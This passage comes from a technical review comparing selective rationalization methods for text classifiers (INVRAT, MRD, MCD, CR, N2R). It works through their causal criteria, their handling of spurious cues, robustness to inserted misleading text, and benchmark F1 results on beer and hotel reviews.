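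Chang and colleagues also prove that selecting the real cause minimizes the worst-case loss in an unknown environment. In their theorem, an adversary can change how the sentences relate to the rating, as long as the smell sentence predicts it as before. The adversary can make the verdict independent of the rating. A predictor that learned to rely on the verdict would still give its predicted rating a probability of 0.9 but be right only half the time, for an average loss of 1.74 bits. A predictor that relied on the smell sentence would still have a loss of 0.47 bits. The same attack works on any rationale that contains one of the cues, so no selection has a lower worst-case loss than the smell sentence alone.

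Like the argument for MMI, the theorem holds only for an ideally trained model, and it covers only the worst case. In a new environment where the verdict still follows the rating, a predictor that used both sentences would have a lower loss than one that used only the real cause.

### Punctuation that predicts the label

For the first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a cue to IMDB film reviews. They divided 25,000 training reviews into two environments and put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it matched only 10% and 30% of the time, so it usually indicated the wrong label.

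| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews in which the model selected the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| INVRAT | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0.00% |

A model that relied only on the mark would have been right in about 20% of the test reviews, so RNP must also have used other words. But the mark lowered its accuracy considerably, and readers of its rationales would have seen a comma or a full stop presented as evidence in most reviews.

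RNP's selection of the mark follows from the criterion and need not be a failure of training. Over the two training environments together, the mark matches the label 80% of the time, so it provides 0.278 bits of information about the label. Selecting it adds only one word to the rationale and provides information that the words of praise or criticism do not contain.

The complement predictor, which discourages codes, would make this problem worse. If the generator left the mark out of the rationale, the complement predictor could use the mark to predict the label, and the training objective would penalize the generator. Chang and colleagues excluded the three-player model from this test because it was bound to select the punctuation.

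The test favoured INVRAT in one respect. Chang and colleagues chose the models' settings on validation reviews in which the mark matched the label only half the time and so carried no information about it. A developer who does not know about a cue has no such reviews to tune on. However, RNP was also tuned on these reviews and still selected the mark.

Ordinary models also fail outside film reviews. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) describes a similar test on beer reviews, in which both RNP and the information-bottleneck model always selected the planted punctuation. Their rationales agreed poorly with human annotations, and their predictions were inaccurate.

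### Reviews in which the ratings agree

The second experiment used naturally occurring cues. Lei and colleagues had selected beer reviews with weakly correlated ratings, but Chang and colleagues selected reviews with strongly correlated ratings. They predicted each rating from the ratings for the other aspects, excluding the overall score, and drew the training data from the half of the reviews with the smallest errors. They sampled 5,000 reviews from the best-predicted quarter for one environment and 5,000 from the next quarter for the other. The validation reviews came from the less predictable half.

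All the models selected a single chunk of text. The table gives their F1 against the human annotations, in per cent.

| Aspect | Words selected | RNP | Three-player model | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
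| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

INVRAT has the highest F1 in eight of the nine rows, and its gains are by far the largest on appearance. Prediction accuracy did little to reveal the other models' mistakes. When the models selected 20 words for appearance, the three-player model had the highest accuracy of the three models on the validation reviews, at 82.56%, but fewer than 16% of the words it selected in the annotated reviews were about appearance.

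Chang and colleagues also set aside 400 reviews per aspect for a test with people. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed which aspect they were about. They guessed most accurately with INVRAT's rationales, for every aspect and length. Like the annotations, this test measures only whether the selected text is on the right topic.

Chang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of good and bad ratings in each beer environment, which conflicts with their theory. In their own three-sentence example, balancing the second environment this way would reverse the result. The verdict would predict the rating with a probability of 0.900 again, while the smell sentence's two probabilities would change to 0.867 and 0.926. The constraint would then accept the verdict, which is an effect of the rating, and reject the smell sentence, which is a cause. The beer environments also differ in how strongly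 the ratings agree with one another, and INVRAT probably learned from this difference, which balancing the labels does not remove.

Other researchers have found INVRAT useful but fallible. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) reports a human evaluation on five beer aspects in which INVRAT ranked second to the paper's own model, ConRAT, which considers several aspects at once. A thesis on the same work, *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), gives an example in which RNP selected identical text for aroma and palate. INVRAT avoided that mistake, but its rationales for palate and taste were wrong.

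### Where do the environments come from?

INVRAT needs environments in which the cues behave differently, and most datasets are not divided this way. Yue and colleagues object that environments are hard to observe and obtain. Even for the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues relied on the ratings for the other aspects rather than on brands. Those ratings gave INVRAT information about the likely cues, which RNP did not have.

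INVRAT also doesn't penalize a cue that predicts the label equally well in every environment. If the punctuation had matched the label 80% of the time in both halves of the film reviews, the second predictor would have been no more accurate with the environment as an input, and INVRAT would not have penalized selecting the mark. A developer therefore has to know roughly what the cues are before choosing the environments.

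Liu and colleagues make this objection more generally in their 2024 paper. INVRAT builds on invariant risk minimisation, a method for training predictors that stay optimal in several environments. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical study of that method, which concludes that it is nearly impossible to divide a dataset so that every misleading feature is removed. They also cite work showing that such methods tend to overfit and are hard to apply to large models. These results concern predictors in general, and Liu and colleagues were proposing a rival to INVRAT, but the first result applies directly to the choice of environments.

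INVRAT can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a real reason for a rating, because a word's meaning can change between environments. For example, "cloudy" may be praise for a wheat beer and a complaint about a pilsner. If the environments were styles of beer, INVRAT would penalise the word even though it is a reason for the rating in both.

The beer data may not fit the theory, because the beer caused both the smell rating and the sentence about smell. The sentence is therefore not guaranteed to predict the rating equally well everywhere, although it may still predict it more consistently than text about other aspects does.

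### Why do later tables place INVRAT below RNP?

In the 2024 tables by Liu and colleagues, INVRAT scores lower than RNP on every beer aspect and at every rationale length. The two sets of scores come from different experiments, so the gap is not strong evidence against INVRAT.

The INVRAT scores come from Yue and colleagues, who could not obtain the data split that Chang and colleagues had used. They trained on the original beer reviews, which are correlated and unbalanced, with about 20 positive reviews of appearance for each negative one. Liu and colleagues copied these scores but ran RNP themselves, on data with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The table gives F1 in per cent.

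| Aspect | Target share of words | INVRAT, from Yue and colleagues | RNP, from Yue and colleagues | RNP, from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 36.2 | 23.6 | 60.0 |
| Appearance | 20% | 62.8 | 42.0 | 73.5 |
| Appearance | 30% | 53.4 | 30.5 | 70.3 |
| Aroma | 10% | 40.1 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| Aroma | 20% | 37.5 | 43.5 | 67.7 |
| Aroma | 30% | 33.8 | 36.4 | 53.9 |
| Palate | 10% | 39.5 | 24.0 | 52.4 |
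| Palate | 20% | 33.5 | 27.8 | 47.0 |
| Palate | 30% | 32.3 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

In the scores from Yue and colleagues, INVRAT leads RNP in seven of the nine rows, with an average F1 of 41.0% against 32.0%. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* copied both models' scores from Yue and colleagues, so INVRAT is mostly ahead there too. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, RNP's average is 55.8%, almost 24 points higher. The order changed in 2024 because only RNP had new scores.

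Balancing the labels could explain much of RNP's improvement. With 20 positive reviews for each negative one, the label has an entropy of only 0.28 bits, so a generator can get a low loss without finding any evidence. Differences in tuning may also have contributed. Nobody has published INVRAT scores for the balanced version, so it is unknown where INVRAT would rank in the 2024 tables.

The same 2024 paper contains a fairer comparison, in which both models use BERT and both scores come from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*. On appearance, INVRAT's F1 is 36.7%, compared with 25.2% for RNP. On aroma, INVRAT scores 33.2% and RNP scores 32.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

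These results favor INVRAT over RNP when one team runs both models on the same data. But RNP's higher scores in 2024 suggest that the cues in ordinary beer reviews mislead it less than the first experiment implied. Chang and colleagues trained on the most correlated half of the collection, where cues are hardest to tell from reasons.

### Does selecting text make a model robust?

A predictor cannot be misled by text it never receives, so a rationale network might resist irrelevant or deceptive additions better than a model that reads the whole input. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting text into the test inputs and comparing an ordinary BERT classifier with BERT versions of the information-bottleneck model and SPECTRA.

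Random words and unrelated sentences from Wikipedia lowered every model's scores by only 1 or 2 points. The third kind of addition was a sentence designed to mislead without changing the correct answer. For a positive review of a beer's appearance, it could be "The tea looks horrible." The table gives scores before and after adding these sentences, averaged over insertions at the start and the end. Scores for SQuAD, a question-answering task, are F1, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

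| Task | Full-text BERT | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the size of the drops in score under attack, which are smaller for the rationale models on four of the five tasks. The rationale models' advantage is less clear in the scores after the attack. Both are far ahead of the full-text model on beer, and the bottleneck model leads on FEVER. On MultiRC all three models score about the same, because the rationale models started with lower accuracy. On SQuAD the full-text model still has the highest score.

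When Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" into hotel reviews, the bottleneck model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" and "new", it did so half the time. In the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea in 20.5% of cases. The hotel model had apparently learned that "dirty" and "clean" predict the rating, but not to distinguish whether they describe the hotel. Training a generator to maximise mutual information does little to teach it that distinction if nearly every "dirty" in the training data refers to a hotel.

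The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned where useful text tends to appear in the dataset.

Training with human rationales did not help the generator avoid misleading text. On MultiRC, it raised the bottleneck model's agreement with the annotations from 15.8% to 36.1%, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model selected the misleading sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. The model's accuracy after the attack was almost the same with and without human rationales. Agreement with people on normal texts is therefore a poor guide to how a generator handles text designed to mislead it.

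Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the generator for selecting them. On FEVER, this raised the bottleneck model's accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its score on unaltered texts. The share of cases in which it selected the real evidence and avoided the misleading sentence rose from 31.8% to 65.4%. Although the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims, training with them helped the generator ignore sentences written to confuse it. However, the inserted sentences were never associated with the label, so this training might not help with a misleading cue that is.

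A model's explanation can also change while its prediction stays the same. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short strings of words that cause this when inserted into any text in a dataset. In one beer review, adding "yet coincidentally first as given" left the correct prediction unchanged but made the model select obviously wrong words. They tested RNP, the information-bottleneck model, SPECTRA, FR and DR on five datasets and found that the attacks made the models select meaningless words more often. Using BERT made the selections easier to disturb, as did training with human rationales.

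Zhang and colleagues had full access to each model's parameters and inserted 25 words at five places in the text, so ordinary readers are unlikely to encounter such inputs. Still, the attacks show that developers cannot confirm that a rationale is stable by checking only the prediction.

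## Can another criterion avoid misleading cues?

INVRAT keeps the MMI criterion and adds a penalty for selections whose link to the label changes between environments. Later methods do not use environments. Some correct MMI with an extra mechanism, while others replace MMI with another rule for choosing the rationale.

### How heavy should a penalty be?

Liu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, write the loss of penalty methods in this general form:

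*L*(*Z*) = *L*(MMI) + λ · *L*(penalty)

They argue that the weight λ is hard to set, and the brand example shows why. In that example, comments on a beer's look determine the look label, while comments on its taste are related to the label only because both depend on the brand. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the taste comments and 0 for filler. It should also be 0 for the comments on look, but trained networks estimate it imperfectly, so suppose their estimate is 0.1. The table gives the total loss in bits.

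| Weight λ | Comments on look | Comments on taste | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 6.80 | 1.00 |

A generator can lower its loss by moving from filler to the taste comments when the weight is below 0.2, and by moving from the taste comments to filler when it is above 0.2. All improvements lead to the comments on look only when the weight is 0.2. A second cue that carried a different amount of information would need a different weight. At a weight of 6, the estimation error alone makes filler appear better than the real reason.

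However, the comments on look have the lowest loss at any weight up to about 5, so the argument is mostly about the path training takes rather than the best solution. Liu and colleagues call their analysis qualitative, and it doesn't establish how often penalty methods get stuck in this way.

### Adjusting for a common cause

Yue and colleagues try to remove the influence of whatever lies behind both the cue and the label. Their method, Inter_RAT, uses backdoor adjustment, a standard calculation in causal inference. In the brand example, a beer with positive taste comments has a good look label 75.6% of the time. Most of those beers come from the reputable brand, whose beers have a good look label 82% of the time, compared with 18% for the others. Backdoor adjustment weights the brands by how common they are overall, not by how common they are among beers with positive taste comments:

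0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.50

After the adjustment, the taste comments say nothing about the look.

The calculation requires data on the common cause, which reviews rarely include, so Yue and colleagues use the set of labels instead. Their model learns one vector per label and mixes these vectors into each word's score, weighting each vector by the label's overall frequency and its similarity to the word. They apply the same adjustment to the predictor, because a length quota longer than the real reason forces some misleading words into the rationale. On beer palate, a version that adjusted only the generator gained less accuracy as the quota rose, and at some lengths lost accuracy.

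Two label vectors are a poor substitute for a brand. If good and bad ratings are equally common, the adjustment reduces to adding a learned mixture of the two vectors. Inter_RAT still beat INVRAT on the original beer reviews, by an average of 10.5 F1 points on appearance, 14.0 on aroma and 1.4 on palate. But when Liu and colleagues ran it on hotel location at 10% sparsity, its F1 was 36.4%, compared with 51.4% for plain RNP. They also class Inter_RAT as a penalty method, but the argument about weights applies to it less directly because the adjustment changes how the networks calculate their outputs.

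### Removing one word at a time

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* proposes a penalty in the stricter sense. Its method, CR (causal rationalization), favors words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. To score a selected word, the program removes it and records how far the predictor's confidence in the correct label *y* falls:

score of word *j* = max(0, *P*(*y* | rationale) − *P*(*y* | rationale without word *j*))

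If removing "lovely" lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. The paper proves that this difference is a lower bound on the probability that selecting the word leads to the label and leaving it out does not. The proof assumes, among other things, that the text contains all the relevant information. The training loss subtracts 0.1 times the average logarithm of (score + 1), so higher scores reduce the loss. According to the paper, the results are not sensitive to this weight unless it is too large.

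Each score requires another run of the predictor, which Liu and colleagues object makes CR feasible only for very short texts. The CR paper reduces the number of runs by testing a random sample of words equal to 5% of the text's length, or about six words in a typical beer review.

A more basic problem is that the score measures an effect on the predictor. If the predictor has learned to rely on a misleading comma, removing the comma lowers the predictor's confidence, so the comma gets a high score. The assumptions in the proof rule this out, but the training procedure does not prevent it.

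CR nevertheless did well when the researchers planted a comma or full stop that matched the label 80% of the time. On aroma, it selected the mark in 37.9% of cases, compared with 97.4% for RNP, 40.3% for INVRAT and 41.2% for FR. On palate, the rates were 3.0% for CR, 55.7% for RNP, 7.2% for INVRAT and 11.6% for FR. The paper describes RNP as always selecting the marks, which is nearly true for aroma but not for palate. FR came close to CR on aroma despite having no mechanism against cues in the data, so ordinary differences in training probably account for much of the gap between CR and RNP.

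In the tests on unaltered beer reviews, all the models used BERT and selected the top 10% of words. CR's F1 on aroma was 39.0%, almost 9 points above the next best model's, but CR led by only about 1 point on appearance and palate.

### Minimum conditional dependence

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* proposes the first replacement for MMI. D-separation is a way to read independence between variables from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. Including B in the set blocks a chain, such as A → B → C, or a fork, such as A ← B → C. When two arrows meet at B, as in A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless the set includes B or anything B causes.

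In the brand example, the path from the taste comments to the label is

taste comments ← brand → comments on look → label

The comments on look are the middle of a chain, so selecting them blocks the path. Once a reader has them, the taste comments add no information about the label. More generally, the paper proves that when the label does not cause anything in the text, a rationale d-separates the unselected text from the label if and only if it contains every direct cause of the label. The rationale can still contain other words, so the method relies on the length penalty to remove them.

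The minimum conditional dependence criterion (MCD) therefore looks for the rationale that leaves the complement and the label as close to independent as possible. If they are fully independent given the rationale, the rationale and the full text give the same label probabilities, so the generator minimises

KL(*P*(*Y* | *X*) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *Z*))

However, minimising the average of this divergence is equivalent to maximising *I*(*Y*; *Z*). With ideal predictors, MCD and MMI rank all selections identically, so MCD is no better than MMI at rejecting a cue.

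MCD's advantage must therefore come from training. Its predictor learns from full reviews as well as rationales, which makes it harder for the predictor to specialise in whatever the generator selects. The generator is trained to match the predictor's probabilities for the full text, rather than directly on the labels. If the predictor gives a mixed review a 70% chance of a good rating, the generator's target is 70% rather than 100%.

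Several results fit this explanation. In the hardest version of the test that starts from a first-word code, MCD recovered to an F1 of 63.1% on palate, 12 points above FR. With BERT, MCD reached 87.1% on the less correlated appearance reviews, and DR did almost as well by changing only the predictor's learning rate.

The original comparison with RNP greatly overstated MCD's advantage. MCD's F1 averaged 62.8% across three beer aspects and three rationale lengths. This average is 31 points above the RNP scores copied from Yue and colleagues, but only 7 points above the newer RNP scores in the 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues.

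### Judging a selection by what it leaves behind

Liu and colleagues went further in 2024 and stopped scoring the rationale at all. Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), scores the complement. It divides the text into the real cause *C*, a misleading cue *S* and noise *N*, and assumes that the cue is related to the label only through a common cause, as the taste comments are. The argument has four steps:

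1. *C* blocks every path from the rest of the text to the label, so the full text gives the same probabilities as the cause alone: *P*(*Y* | *C*, *S*, *N*) = *P*(*Y* | *C*).
2. Removing the noise leaves *C* and *S*. Since *S* adds nothing once *C* is known, *P*(*Y* | *C*, *S*) = *P*(*Y* | *C*).
3. Removing the cue leaves *C* and *N*, and in the same way *P*(*Y* | *C*, *N*) = *P*(*Y* | *C*).
4. Removing the cause leaves only *S* and *N*, and the probabilities change.

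Suppose a review praises a beer's look and criticises its taste. The chance that the look is labelled good is 90%, and deleting the comments on taste leaves it at 90%. Deleting the comments on look instead lowers it to 24.4%.

The generator therefore maximises

KL(*P*(*Y* | *X*) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *X*₋*Z*))

On average this equals *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *X*₋*Z*), the information about the label that the text loses when the rationale is removed. In the brand example, the two criteria give these scores in bits:

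| Selected text | MMI: information it carries | MRD: information lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0 | 0 |
| Comments on taste | 0.198 | 0 |
| Comments on look | 0.531 | 0.333 |

Both criteria score the comments on look best. Under MRD, though, a generator that selects filler does not improve its objective by switching to the taste comments, and this requires no tuning of a penalty weight. MRD is close to using comprehensiveness as the only objective. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* had used the complement in addition to MMI.

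Training alternates between two updates. First, the predictor learns to predict the label from the full text and from the complement. Then the generator changes its selection to push those two predictions apart, subject to the usual target length and contiguity penalty.

Liu and colleagues ran most of the models with five random seeds. The table gives average F1 at about 10% sparsity, with the standard deviation in brackets.

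| Aspect | RNP | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 60.0 (1.2) | 63.9 (1.2) | 65.7 (1.1) |
| Beer aroma | 43.5 (21.7) | 65.8 (0.8) | 68.1 (1.9) |
| Beer palate | 52.4 (1.2) | 53.1 (1.9) | 63.5 (1.9) |
| Hotel location | 51.4 (1.0) | 52.7 (2.4) | 54.4 (1.6) |
| Hotel service | 43.1 (0.5) | 44.7 (1.3) | 46.3 (1.5) |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 (0.4) | 35.9 (0.4) | 36.6 (0.5) |

MRD beats both RNP and MCD on every aspect at all three rationale lengths. Its average lead is 7.2 points over RNP and 2.3 over MCD. Only RNP with added noise scores higher than MRD in any of the 18 settings, reaching 37.6% on cleanliness at the 10% length.

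The 10.4-point lead over MCD on palate at 10% sparsity is unusually large. It shrinks to 3.6 points at 20% and 0.1 at 30%. The 2023 paper also tested a version of MCD that measures the same dependence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That version scored 58.0% on palate at 10% sparsity, which would close almost half the gap.

With BERT, MRD's F1 was 54.6% on appearance and 55.1% on aroma, compared with 39.0% and 49.1% for CR. But the standard deviation on appearance was 8.8 points, so some runs did much worse than others.

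### When the cue is an effect of the label

The argument for MRD fails if the label, or whatever produced it, also affects other parts of the text. In Chang and colleagues' three-sentence example, the smell sentence is a cause of the smell rating, the overall verdict is an effect of that rating, and the palate sentence is neither. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues apply MRD to this example, so the following calculation is not from their papers.

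The full review carries 0.742 bits of information about the rating. The palate sentence depends only on the other two sentences and chance, so removing it leaves this amount unchanged.

Removing the smell sentence leaves the verdict and the palate sentence. These agree in 91% of reviews, and the rating then matches them 94.0% of the time, which leaves 0.329 bits of uncertainty. In the other 9%, the rating is a coin toss. The remaining uncertainty is

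0.91 × 0.329 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.390 bits

The two sentences therefore carry 0.610 bits, and removing the smell sentence loses 0.742 − 0.610 = 0.132 bits.

Removing the verdict gives the same result, because swapping the smell sentence and the verdict changes none of the probabilities. Each matches the rating 90% of the time, independently of the other once the rating is known, and both affect the palate sentence in the same way.

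| Selected sentence | Role | MMI score (bits) | MRD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | Cause | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Overall verdict | Effect | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Palate | Bystander | 0.531 | 0 |

Unlike MMI, MRD rejects the bystander, but it cannot distinguish the cause from the effect. In Chang and colleagues' second environment, where the smell sentence is positive 60% of the time, MRD favors the verdict by about 0.004 bits.

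MRD does worse than MMI in this example if the rationale may contain two sentences. Any pair leaves out one sentence, and each sentence carries 0.531 bits, so MRD gives all three pairs the same score. It could therefore select the verdict and the palate sentence, leaving out the real cause. MMI would select the smell sentence and the verdict, which at least includes the cause.

Planted punctuation is also an effect of the label, because researchers choose the mark after they know the label. Suppose the words of a review indicate the right label 90% of the time and the mark does so 80%. Removing the mark then loses 0.105 bits, so MRD does not treat it as noise. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* acknowledges such exceptions, citing ColorMNIST, a set of images that people edit according to their labels. It argues that most real datasets are safe because annotators do not change a text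 after labelling it.

That defence does not apply to the beer reviews, because their writers also chose the ratings. Take the review that calls a dark brown beer the best thing its writer has drunk all year. Removing that verdict would lose 0.123 bits of information about the look rating, while removing the description of the look would lose 0.212 bits. MRD would therefore rank the description first, but it would still add the verdict if the length limit allowed it.

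### What happens when a review repeats itself?

MMI and MRD behave in opposite ways when several passages support the same label. Suppose three sentences about a beer's look are independent signs of the label, each right 90% of the time. These are the gains in bits from selecting them one after another:

| Selection | Gain under MMI | Gain under MRD |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.53 | 0.12 |
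| Second sentence | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Third sentence | 0.12 | 0.53 |

MMI gives the generator little reward for selecting the rest of the evidence once it has selected some, while MRD gives it little reward for selecting the first pieces. If each of the three sentences determines the label on its own, MRD's gain is zero until the generator has selected all three. If the rationale has room for only one or two of them, selecting real evidence earns no more than selecting filler. This could easily happen at 10% sparsity in the appearance reviews, where the marked passages are usually longer than the rationale.

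The published scores show that nearly all the words MRD selected in that setting were in the marked passages. That suggests repetition is rarely this complete, at least for the trained predictor.

Repetition also lets a rationale minimize MCD's training objective without containing everything its theorem requires. If the rationale contains one of three conclusive sentences, it gives the same probabilities as the full text, so the divergence is already zero. But the other two sentences are also direct causes, which the theorem requires the rationale to contain. The divergence doesn't detect their absence because it measures only probabilities, which can be equal even when a path in the theorem's diagram is open.

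### A predictor that never receives the rationale

MRD's predictor is trained on full reviews and complements, but never on the rationale alone. It uses the full text to predict the label of a new review, so any word could have affected the prediction, and the exclusion guarantee is lost. Running the predictor on only the rationale would not be a good solution, because at 10% sparsity it was trained on texts with all or about 90% of their words, and its output for the remaining 10% could be arbitrary.

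A separate classifier trained on the finished selections, as in FRESH, would restore the guarantee for its own predictions. Liu and colleagues do not report prediction accuracy for such a classifier or for MRD itself, so their tables show that MRD finds the marked text but not whether its rationales are sufficient to predict the label. This omission matters much more to someone who wants a classifier with a verifiable basis for its decisions than to someone who wants to explain the data.

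MCD keeps the guarantee. Its predictor also trains on the full text, but it trains on the rationale too and can make the final prediction from the rationale alone.

### The size of a representation

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues start from the small gain that a second or third sentence brings and propose a criterion that does not use the predictor's output. They first measured the effect on a trained RNP predictor for beer aroma. They took the passages that people had marked and replaced some of the words with random words from elsewhere in the same review. As they restored the marked words, accuracy rose and the loss fell, but both changes slowed once about 60% of the words were correct.

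The sigmoid function at the predictor's output causes part of the slowdown. Doubling the score from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98.

The predictor's encoder turns the selected words into a vector, Enc(*Z*), before the last layer turns that vector into a prediction. The length of this vector, the square root of the sum of its squared components, grew faster as more of the marked words returned. The new method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), trains the generator to make the vector as long as possible by minimising

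−log ‖Enc(*Z*)‖

The predictor still trains on the rationale and the label in the normal way, so N2R keeps the exclusion guarantee.

The justification comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weight matrix usually responds strongly to only some directions. For example, a matrix might keep the first of two coordinates and set the second to zero. The inputs (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same length, but their outputs have lengths 5 and 0. Liu and colleagues expect that words the network has learned to use will resemble the first input and that other words will resemble the second.

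They compared the methods at about 15% sparsity, again with five seeds. A2I is the method with the attacker, and the last column gives results for a generator trained on both the prediction loss and the vector length. All figures are F1 scores in per cent.

| Aspect | RNP | A2I | N2R | N2R with MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
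| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

N2R also improved predictions, from 78.2% to 82.3% on appearance and from 81.7% to 86.9% on aroma. On a dataset of graphs, it raised F1 from 36.4% to 40.2%.

Combining the two objectives works best on all four aspects, which weakens the case for abandoning MMI. Liu and colleagues explain that the objectives help at different stages. The prediction loss changes most when the generator has found few of the right words, and the vector length changes most when it has found nearly all of them.

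N2R does not distinguish a cause from a misleading cue. If the predictor has learned that praise for the taste goes with a good look rating, that praise should also produce a long vector. The generator's loss does not contain the label, so the generator gets information about the label only through the predictor. A predictor trained on the wrong words could therefore reinforce their selection, as in interlocking. The results suggest this is uncommon on these datasets, but the researchers did not test N2R with planted cues.

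The main tables do not compare N2R with MCD or MRD either. The closest comparison is with BERT at about 10% sparsity, where N2R and MRD were both tested against the same published scores. MRD had the higher F1 on appearance (54.6% to N2R's 49.9%), and N2R had the higher F1 on aroma (57.6% to MRD's 55.1%). Both differences are smaller than MRD's standard deviation on appearance, so neither criterion has a clear advantage.
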